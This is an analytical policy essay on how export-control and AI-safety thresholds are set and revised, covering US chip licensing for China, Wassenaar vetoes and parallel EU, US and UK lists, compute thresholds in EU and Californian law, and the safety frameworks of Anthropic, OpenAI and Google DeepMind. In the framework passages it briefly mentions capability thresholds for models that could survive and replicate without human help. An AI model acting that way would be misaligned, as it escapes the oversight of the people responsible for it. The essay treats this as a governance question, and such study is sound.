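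In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the transfer-rate condition, so a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence whatever its transfer rate. The bureau also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have divided one powerful chip into several small ones for the buyer to join together, as buyers had once done with small computers. A lower band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

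Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is just below 3.2. When a numerical limit is published, a manufacturer knows exactly what it may sell, so its engineers will aim for the highest permitted figure. The H20 also had fast memory, which matters a great deal when a trained model is answering users but isn't measured by TPP or density.

### Licensing for China in 2025 and 2026

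The US government stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, although the chip was below the published limits. Three months later it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December, JD Supra reported, President Trump announced that companies could sell China the much more powerful H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X if they paid the government a 25% fee.

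The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials began to judge applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second case by case, instead of presuming that they would refuse them. The revision did not raise the level at which a chip needs a licence. The United States had changed its drone policy in the same way, by altering how officials decide on applications while leaving the list unchanged.

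The new limits are close to the products' actual specifications. According to AMD's published specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The new limits also cover memory bandwidth, which the 2023 limits had missed in the H20.

Applicants have to meet several conditions:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
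- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may total no more than half of what US customers have received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must check samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited users can't reach the chips remotely.

The cap on shipments restricts quantity, on which an AI developer's computing power depends. The old MTOPS limits applied to one machine at a time, so a buyer could order as many permitted machines as it liked. A cap of half the US total is still generous for a popular chip. Exports to Chinese companies' operations in other countries still face a presumption of refusal.

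In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, after China had approved them under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that US licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

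Companies can also get computing power without importing chips by renting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres already doing this had 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on, but exempts US companies there that meet reporting requirements.

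### Does Chinese supply justify looser limits?

Supporters of sales can argue that China now makes its own AI chips, so a US refusal to sell only gives Chinese manufacturers more customers. James reported in August 2026 that domestic chips dominated the Chinese market and that the H200 had probably arrived too late for Nvidia. Kessler also said in a January statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". If Chinese developers keep using American chips, they also keep writing software for those chips, which makes it harder for a Chinese manufacturer to persuade them to switch.

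But a large share of the home market is weak evidence that Chinese chips are comparable to the H200 in quality and available in sufficient quantity, as the general US test for foreign availability would require. China restricts imports of the American chips, so its own manufacturers would have a large share even if their products were worse. ByteDance and Tencent still took H200s, which suggests that domestic supply did not meet all their needs.

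US rules on supercomputers and advanced chipmaking contain a looser version of the test. Officials review a licence application case by case if a foreign-made item outside US control performs the same function. The applicant does not have to show that the foreign item is as good or that there is enough of it, but still needs a licence.

The bureau justified the January rule by citing the security benefits of American leadership in AI, not by making a finding of this kind. Those benefits depend partly on Chinese companies buying enough American chips to keep using American software, and by the summer of 2026 those companies had received very few of the chips.

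## What states do when consensus is blocked

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has vetoed several proposed Wassenaar controls. Governments that wanted these controls have put them into their own laws. The United States, the EU and Britain now require export licences for quantum computers and chipmaking tools that are not on the Wassenaar list. They appear to have no joint procedure for removing these controls.

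### What Wassenaar still adopts

The vetoes have not stopped the yearly revision. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook chapter *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that the regimes still made incremental updates to their lists in 2025.

In December 2024, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and metal-powder technology, and clarified entries on directed-energy weapons, control systems for submersible vehicles and coated wafers for chipmaking. A year later, they deleted the entries on temperature sensors and underwater vision systems, and clarified others on parachutes and ceramic composites. The chair's statement for 2025 mentions no new controls, but it gives only examples of that year's changes.

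The additions made in 2024 show that some accounts overstate the deadlock. CSIS's *Wa Wa Wassenaar* describes consensus on anything as "virtually impossible" while Russia participates, and Helder (2025), in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, writes that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since 2022.

Members can agree on one part of a field but not the rest. In December 2024, they agreed on the powders used to print metal parts. The United States had put its own controls on equipment for printing such parts that September, because no regime listed it.

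The next Plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary, with South Korea in the chair. No outcome statement appears to have been published by 5 December.

### What Russia has blocked

Wassenaar's confidentiality rule means that there is no official list of vetoed proposals. The best evidence is what their supporters later adopted by themselves. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, a law firm's briefing, explains that the EU gave a separate series of numbers to items that Wassenaar had blocked but EU states supported. The additions it describes include:

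- quantum computers, which calculate with the physics of single particles, and the cooling systems they need
- machines that deposit, print and etch the layers of a chip
- certain advanced chips, such as those that a customer can rewire after purchase.

Press summaries of the same EU update also mention peptide synthesisers. The controls on those came from the Australia Group, which does not include Russia, so they are not evidence of a Russian veto.

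Russia's reasons are known only second-hand. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) summarises a CSIS analysis, which says Russia values its seat as a mark of international status and wants to keep the arrangement from being turned against it and to stop proposals that could harm its economy or security. *Export Controls Beyond Security*, a Scowcroft issue brief, adds that Russia has reportedly used the members' exchange of information to gather intelligence.

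A veto by one state also means that other doubters don't have to state a position, so outsiders can't tell whether a blocked proposal would have passed without Russia. Support was certainly broad, though, since at least 30 of the 42 members now control some of these items: the 26 that belong to the EU, plus the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia.

### From a failed proposal to a national control

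The workaround begins inside Wassenaar and generally follows these steps:

1. A state submits a proposal, and the experts negotiate a technical text as usual.
2. Russia refuses to join the consensus, so the Plenary cannot adopt the text.
3. Governments that supported the text write it, or something very close to it, into their national lists.
4. They ease trade with other states that have done the same.
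5. In the EU, the Commission adds the items to the common list once every member state has accepted them.

States that act separately can still use control parameters that experts from many delegations have already examined, which makes their rules more alike than if each state had drafted its own parameters.

### The American exception for matching controls

The United States made the fourth step part of its regulations on 6 September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) introduced controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, metal 3D printing and the technology for a new type of transistor used in the most advanced chips. Most of these items have numbers in a new "900 series", such as 4A906 for quantum computers, which the EU later listed as 4A506. But some of the chipmaking controls went into an existing entry, so an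 exporter cannot always tell from the number whether a regime agreed to a control.

The rule set a worldwide licence requirement with an exception, called Implemented Export Controls, for countries whose own rules match. The bureau keeps a table of eligible countries for each item, so a country can qualify for quantum computers but not for 3D printers. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum*, the first countries in the table were close allies in Western Europe, plus Australia and Japan.

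Suppose an American company wants to send a cooling system for a quantum computer to a laboratory in Tokyo. If the table shows that Japan controls the same item, the company can ship it under the exception without applying for a licence. If not, the company must apply, but officials apply a presumption of approval because Japan is in a group of friendly countries. They apply a presumption of refusal to exports to China or Russia.

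The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) presents the licence exception as a way for more countries to join. A close ally gains little beyond saved time and paperwork, since its companies would probably have received their licences anyway. A country outside the friendly group has more to gain, because officials judge its applications case by case, but it would have to persuade Washington that its controls are equivalent.

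The rule took effect on the day it was published, and the bureau asked for comments afterwards. For quantum items going to friendly countries, it gave companies 60 days to apply for licences or change their procedures. The United States still formally regards Wassenaar as the right place for these controls, because the 2018 Act requires the government to seek to add them to the regime's list.

### The EU's 500 series

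European governments also began with national lists. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden all adopted controls on emerging technologies, though the legal form and coverage varied. WorldECR reported that more than half of EU member states had some controls beyond the common list by October 2025.

Traders could exploit differences between these lists because goods generally move between EU states without an export licence. A trader could buy a machine in a state that controls it, move it to one that does not and export it from there, which the Commission calls "forum shopping". EU law offers a partial remedy, which states do not have to use. The Commission publishes a compilation of national lists, most recently in July 2026, and a member state may require a licence for an item on another member's list, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of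 national dual-use control lists* (2026).

The 2025 update of the EU's common list added the blocked items. In EU codes, the first of the three digits after the letter shows where a control comes from. Wassenaar items have a 0, and items that Wassenaar had not adopted now have a 5, so they are called the "500 series". According to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, the Commission argued that uniform controls were more effective and transparent and gave companies equal conditions.

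The series grew in November 2026, when an update expanded 3B501, on chipmaking equipment, to cover tools for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, cleaning single wafers, and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns. The update also added more integrated circuits, certain power switches and a type of rotation sensor to 3A501, on electronic components, according to AEB.

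The EU avoided the veto, but its first 500-series entries still took about as long as an ordinary Wassenaar change. The Commission raised the idea in a White Paper of 24 January 2024, and the entries came into force nearly 22 months later, on 15 November 2025. Part of the delay came from finding a legal route and getting every member state to agree, which should be quicker the second time. Even so, the Commission put the 2026 additions into the same annual update as everything else.

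Britain has followed a similar course. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) reported that the UK would adopt entries like the 500 series on 16 December 2025, having already controlled some of the items. The regulations that ministers laid in November 2026 go further on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. The official notice, reproduced by Mr. Sanctions, lists these separately from the changes the regimes agreed in 2025 and attributes them to the UK's "wider international commitments". It does not name the other governments or describe their commitments to each other.

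Small differences between the British and EU lists matter even inside the United Kingdom, because EU dual-use rules still apply in Northern Ireland. A company with factories in Belfast and Glasgow has to check both lists.

### Is the EU's legal basis sound?

The Commission may amend the common list only under Article 17(1) of the EU's dual-use regulation. Any changes must conform to commitments that member states have accepted "as members of the international non-proliferation regimes" or by ratifying a treaty. Until 2025 the Commission used this power to copy what the regimes had adopted.

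The memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) interprets the clause more broadly, to include promises that member states make as Wassenaar members to control items that Wassenaar has "not yet" added to its list.

There are good reasons to doubt this reading. A vetoed proposal creates no commitment at Wassenaar, so the member states had to make one separately, among themselves. If that separate commitment is enough, the regime's own decision no longer matters, and the reference to the regimes barely limits the Commission. Cyprus is also not a Wassenaar member, so it cannot have accepted a commitment as one. The Commission itself had held that, except for surveillance technology, the EU lacked authority to adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes, because individual states, not the Commission, hold the seats at bodies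 such as Wassenaar.

On the other side, Article 17(1) refers to what states have accepted rather than what a regime has adopted. In effect, the EU replaced a consensus of 42 states with one of its own 27 members. All 27 governments accepted the additional controls, so no control was imposed on a state that opposed it, and neither Parliament nor the Council blocked the regulation.

That makes a political challenge unlikely, but a company that loses a sale could still ask a court to rule on the entry. A more explicit legal basis would be safer, and the European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*, which is gathering views for an evaluation of the whole regulation, is an opportunity to write one.

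The EU also limited this power to five years from 9 September 2021 and required the Commission to report on its use at least nine months before the end. The Commission's report is dated 24 July 2026, less than seven weeks before the period ended. In it, the Commission asks for a tacit extension of another five years and mentions the additional Wassenaar commitments in a single clause. The Commission announced the 2026 update five days after the first period ended, so that update presumably relied on the extension.

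### Wassenaar without Russia, a new regime or parallel lists

Officials and researchers have discussed three long-term answers to the veto. One is "Wassenaar minus one", in which the other 41 members expel Russia or carry on without it. US and EU officials debated both versions at a January 2024 meeting of their Trade and Technology Council. Either version would let members keep a working list and an experienced secretariat.

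An attempt to expel Russia would almost certainly fail, since Russia would not vote for its own removal or leave voluntarily. Inside U.S. Trade's *BIS considering 'what comes next' for multilateral export control regimes* quotes a US Commerce Department official acknowledging that the arrangement has no mechanism for removing members. Governments that have kept up trade with Russia, such as India, Türkiye and South Africa, might not want to expel it either. The other 41 members could meet without Russia, but any of them could still veto a proposal. CSIS also complains that one decision-making meeting a year is too slow, and Russia's departure would not change that schedule.

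Another answer is to create a new regime. Tobin, a former US National Security Council official, called for smaller, more agile groups, each made up of the countries able to produce a given technology, such as advanced AI (Export Compliance Daily, *Wassenaar Can't Adapt to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says*, 2022). Fewer states would have to agree, and all of them would understand the product. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* cites weak enforcement as another reason for change, because Wassenaar members cannot make each other apply the controls.

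A new regime would probably take time to create. Wassenaar's lists took effect three years after the decision to close CoCom, even though its founders had CoCom's lists to work from. Wolf and Weinstein, who support a new regime, also expect it to take many years. In the meantime, they want allied governments to agree on the legal powers and resources that each national agency needs to enforce controls outside the existing regimes. This is sensible, because agreed controls achieve little if one partner has no officials to apply them.

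A group limited to producers of advanced chips would also leave out most of the countries that diverted goods pass through. European Parliament researchers found, in a briefing reported by WorldECR, that Western components still reached Russia through places such as Hong Kong, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

The last option is to keep using the existing parallel lists. A government can change its own list without waiting for Plenary. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes these lists as an early step toward a new regime, if the states involved can align their strategies.

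Parallel lists depend on political agreement, which is hard to sustain. SIPRI reports that Western arms embargoes on Russia, which rely on the same kind of agreement, became less coordinated in 2025 after US policy changed. Parallel lists also give small states less protection from large ones. The Dutch company ASML makes the world's leading lithography machines, and the Netherlands had cooperated with Washington on restricting sales to China. The United States still extended its own controls to two older generations of ASML's machines in October 2023. The Dutch could have vetoed a common control on those machines at Wassenaar, but not an American national rule.

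Wassenaar's broad membership gives its list a standing that an allied list lacks. Molnár calls the lists a global standard and a "public good", and the arrangement regularly discusses them with 45 non-member partner countries. A government in Asia or Africa can copy a Wassenaar entry without taking sides, while copying the 500 series, which is just as public, could look like joining a Western policy against China.

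None of the three options would bring China into the controls. China is not a member of Wassenaar, would not become one if Russia left, and would probably be the main target of a new regime. Admitting it would add another member that could veto changes, but controls agreed without it will lose their effect as Chinese suppliers catch up.

For now, parallel lists are the best of these options, as long as the states that use them also keep working through Wassenaar. Wassenaar still produces clarifications and deletions that benefit exporters everywhere, and the allies would lose these if they left. SIPRI notes that nobody made a serious effort to dismantle the existing instruments in 2025.

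### Taking an item off a parallel list

The United States, the EU and Britain do not appear to have a documented joint procedure for removing an item from their parallel lists. They have not announced a common review date or a shared test of foreign availability.

| List | Who decides to add an item | Rule for removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar list | All 42 members, by consensus | Consensus again; the published criteria include foreign availability |
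| US 900 series | The US government | A new US rule; the 2018 Act allows, but does not require, a review if the regime has not listed the item within three years |
| EU 500 series | The Commission, after all member states accept | Another amendment; the Commission's memorandum gives no test or date |
| UK equivalents | Ministers, by regulations laid before Parliament | New regulations; the 2026 notice gives no test or date |

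Removing an item from a list that Russia never agreed to should in one respect be easier than at Wassenaar, because Russia cannot block the deletion and each government can act under its own law. But a government that acts alone risks losing the American exception for that item, which depends on matching controls. If Japan dropped a type of cooling system that it thought no longer mattered, the United States could remove Japan from the table for that item, and American suppliers would then need licences to sell it to Japanese customers. The exception thus encourages countries to adopt the same controls but gives them no way to coordinate their removal.

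The European Commission presumably could not delete a 500-series entry on its own initiative either. Article 17(1) ties the list to member states' commitments and any changes to them, so the states would probably have to change those commitments first. A single government that wanted to keep the control could hold up the others, as Russia does at Wassenaar.

An American exporter could try the foreign availability procedure from the 1980s, but it covers only national security controls. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security also placed these items under a separate regional stability control, explaining that no regime had yet adopted them. A company that won its case by proving that China makes an equivalent product could therefore still need a licence under the regional stability control.

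An item can be removed from one control list and still be controlled under another. After the first 500-series entries came into force, EU states began to repeal national controls that duplicated them. The Netherlands published its changes on 24 November 2025, backdated to 15 November, according to Hogan Lovells. Dutch exporters still needed a licence, now under the EU entry. Similarly, if Russia ever dropped its objections and Wassenaar adopted the items, they would leave the parallel lists but remain controlled.

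This gap matters more for the blocked items than for most others because they are new technologies with few producers. Governments therefore know little about their eventual civil markets, and limits that look high today may soon cover ordinary equipment. At Wassenaar, routine complaints from industry can become proposals in the next annual round. But an exporter that wants a 500-series entry relaxed must persuade its own government, which must then find a way to raise the matter with its partners.

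Controls that states adopt outside Wassenaar could have end dates more safely than Wassenaar's own controls, because Russia has no say in renewing them. If the other states let one lapse, any state could still renew it in its own law. The states could copy Wassenaar's validity note, set each new entry to expire after three years unless renewed, and publish the expiry date next to the text.

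## How AI compute and capability thresholds are kept current

Rules for advanced AI usually take effect at one of two kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A capability threshold is something the model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Legislators have mostly chosen compute thresholds because a developer can work out the figure before training starts. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which they set in published safety frameworks along with the safeguards required at each level.

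None of these thresholds needs the consent of 42 states to change. One American limit would even have moved without any official decision.

### A limit tied to the strongest open model

In January 2025 the United States added AI model weights to its control list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) introduced controls on advanced chips and on the weights of "certain closed" AI models. The regulation, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091, which required companies to get a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

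The entry had two exclusions. It did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also left out any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one, which, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, let the limit "float upwards". For a closed model, the limit was in effect

max(10^26, C)

where C is the number of operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model.

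Meta had reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model with a published figure at the time, so the limit stood at 10^26. If another developer had then published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a company with a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 could have exported its weights without a licence from that day, and no official would have had to make a finding of foreign availability. The Cryptography Note adjusts itself in a similar way, but it decontrols the product that goes on general sale, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have decontrolled a company's closed model because another developer had published a different one.

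In its explanation of the rule, the bureau said it exempted open-weight models because they were less powerful than the best closed ones and because, for the time being, the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. The exemption had no end date, even though both reasons could have stopped being true.

The floating limit also relied on a poor measure of what a model can do. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model published in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a fragment of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of Llama's figure, yet DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama on many tests. An efficient open-weight model could therefore have matched the controlled models without raising the limit,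 and American companies would still have needed licences for weights no more capable than those anyone could download for free.

Exporters would also have had to find out how much compute another party had used to train a model. According to ArentFox Schiff, they could have classified the model themselves using official guidance, relied on technical opinions from two government bodies, or asked the bureau to classify it.

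None of this was tried in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security later confirmed that it had never enforced the rule.

The formal deletion took much longer. In February 2026 the bureau sent the White House a rule that was expected to rescind parts of the framework, then withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the 2025 announcement was a rule that Congress had a right to review. Pillsbury reports that GAO decided the instruction not to enforce was such a rule but the planned rescission was not yet final. The text therefore stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until the bureau rescinded it in its remote-access rule of 19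 November 2026, 555 days after the announcement. The delay did exporters little harm because nobody was enforcing the entry, but it shows that a government can be slow to delete a control even when it needs no other state's agreement.

### Compute thresholds in EU and Californian law

The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, which imposes the same duties on its developer.

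Article 51(3) of the Act lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, the same kind of regulation it uses to update the dual-use list. Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The Commission is to act "when necessary" to reflect technological change, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, but the Act sets no timetable for reviewing the threshold. The Commission has more discretion here than with the dual-use list because it doesn't have to wait for a regime or all 27 governments to agree.

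California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend any changes to the legislature, which alone can make them. It must consider the thresholds used in federal law and international standards. It must also consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These questions resemble Wassenaar's requirement that an entry be clear and objective, but none of them concerns whether similar models are available elsewhere.

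| Rule | Threshold in operations | Who can change it | How often | Grounds | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Diffusion Rule, rescinded | 10^26, or the figure for the most advanced open model if higher | Nobody had to; the bureau could also amend the rule | Whenever a developer published a large enough model | Publication | Exempt |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | When necessary | Technological change | Covered |
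| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature, advised by a state department | Yearly review | Technology, other standards, simplicity, verifiability | Covered |

The two laws still in force, the EU's and California's, cover open-weight models because they regulate what the developer does, and a developer can test a model for dangerous abilities whether or not it later publishes the weights. Export controls are meant to keep a model from certain buyers, which is pointless once everyone can download it.

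### Why a fixed number goes wrong in two directions

The computer limits of the 1990s became outdated as machines got faster, so officials had to raise them. A compute threshold for AI also becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations.

*Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024) estimates how quickly the largest training runs have grown since 2010. At 4.5 times a year, the compute used in the largest runs grows tenfold in about 18 months, so a threshold that covers only the most advanced models when legislators write it soon covers many more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028, which is an argument for raising it.

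But *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, about 1.3 × 10^25. The new model would fall well below California's threshold even though it could do as much as a model the law covers today, which is an argument for lowering the threshold. The AI Act's phrase about algorithmic improvements would justify a change in either direction, so the Commission must first decide whether to cover the leading models of the day or all models above a fixed level of danger.

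Kumar and Manning also examined a limit set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, which would keep regulators' workload steady. The approach resembles the MTOPS-era proposal to index the computer limit to a public ranking, and it has the same weakness, because the limit would rise as the largest training runs grew, even if models just below it had become dangerous.

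Researchers disagree about how useful compute thresholds are. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends them as a first filter, because developers can measure compute early and cheaply. The paper recommends using them to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and basing decisions about safeguards on tests of what the models can do. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that a hard-coded threshold is likely to fail. The disagreement matters less if crossing the threshold only leads to testing and notification. A badly placed threshold then wastes some effort or misses some models, and officials can correct individual cases, as the EU's presumption lets them do. The Diffusion Rule did not allow such corrections, because the threshold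 alone determined whether a company needed a licence.

### Who can change a company's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) has the clearest amendment procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences. The policy sets no interval for reviewing thresholds, but it requires a report every three to six months on the risks of the company's models, including whether any model has crossed a threshold.

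In practice, Anthropic has changed the policy often. It released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and three more versions by 26 May, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The July update was the fourth revision in 134 days. Not all of these revisions affected thresholds. The table lists the threshold changes recorded in the version history, apart from the general rewrite of February 2026.

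| Version | Change to a threshold | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | The ability to survive and replicate without human help now led to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards | Looser |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for models that significantly advance AI research | Stricter |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for substantially helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Stricter |
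| 2.1, March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold into two levels | Mainly a clarification |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Specified that AI progress must double, not just researchers' productivity | Rules out an easier reading |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear from the log |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Specified that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would be much slower without AI | Narrower |

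Anthropic's AI research threshold shows how hard it is to define a capability. The company considers it met if models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one, so a field that normally advances ninefold in a year would have to advance 81-fold (9 × 9). The company says in its log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Wassenaar's experts avoid this difficulty by choosing properties that an exporter can find on a data sheet.

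The two changes in 2026 made this threshold harder to reach, or at least excluded readings under which Anthropic would have reached it sooner. But on 10 November the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the system card for Anthropic's newest model, dated the day before, had said that the model did not meet it. Both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear whether several of Anthropic's commitments apply, because those commitments take effect when a model crosses the threshold and the company had not named one that had.

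OpenAI revises its framework less often. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) has two capability levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models that contain the thresholds. The group only makes recommendations about individual AI models, and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI reviews the areas of risk it tracks "periodically" or when it learns something important.

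The framework also has a test for including an area of risk, much as Wassenaar has criteria for listing an item. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In version 2, OpenAI used this test to drop persuasion, which did not fit its definition of severe harm. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research. These two changes are the closest to deletions in the document, and OpenAI gave a paragraph of reasons for each.

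OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach that level in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, with the rules for the Critical level still being written, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra Critical, making it the first model at that level. Version 2 of the framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The rewrite was not simply a way to escape the rules, since new monitoring was expected to add about 20% to computing costs.

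Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.0 (22 September 2025), commits the company to updating the framework at least once a year, and sooner if the company has reason to think it is no longer adequate. The company first assesses whether the framework still suits the risks and whether staff have followed it. It may then change the framework's thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Internal governance bodies decide whether the safeguards for a particular model are good enough.

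| Framework | Who may change a threshold | Review interval | Response to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the Trust | None for thresholds; risk reports every 3 to 6 months | May weigh rivals' risks, with extra disclosure and approval; must match strong rivals in some cases |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models that set thresholds | "Periodically" | May adjust safeguards under three conditions |
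| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | The company, after an internal assessment | At least yearly | Adoption may depend on whether others do the same |

California's SB 53 now sets a minimum for all three. It requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It also fines companies that break their own published frameworks. A company can therefore reduce its legal duties by rewriting its framework, as long as it publicly justifies the change. OpenAI has partly separated its legal obligations from its Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a governance framework for its obligations in California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

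### What a rival's release changes

None of the three companies automatically raises a capability threshold when a rival releases a similar model. Two important thresholds cannot rise this way because their baselines are fixed. OpenAI measures the help a model gives to a would-be weapon maker against the tools available in 2021. The baseline for Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A new model would therefore still cross these thresholds even if a rival had already published one that could do the same thing. The Diffusion Rule's limit, by contrast, rose with the best model on offer.

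Under section 4.3 of its framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires after a model crosses a threshold if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Even if section 4.3 is not used, the advisory group considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient.

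The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it may only slow one. Suppose three companies have the same clause and a fourth releases a model with almost no safeguards. Each of the three could then lower its safeguards to slightly above the fourth's level without breaking its promise. The condition that overall risk must not increase offers better protection, but the company that wants to relax its safeguards decides whether that condition is met. Under the US foreign availability procedure, the Defense Department could at least dispute the Commerce Department's findings.

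Anthropic changed its approach in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

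Anthropic can now argue that its models add little to a risk that other developers already create. If it does, it must publish what it knows about competitors, explain how they affected its reasoning, and describe its efforts to persuade governments to act. If the argument plays a major role in the decision to proceed, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. An ordinary report needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

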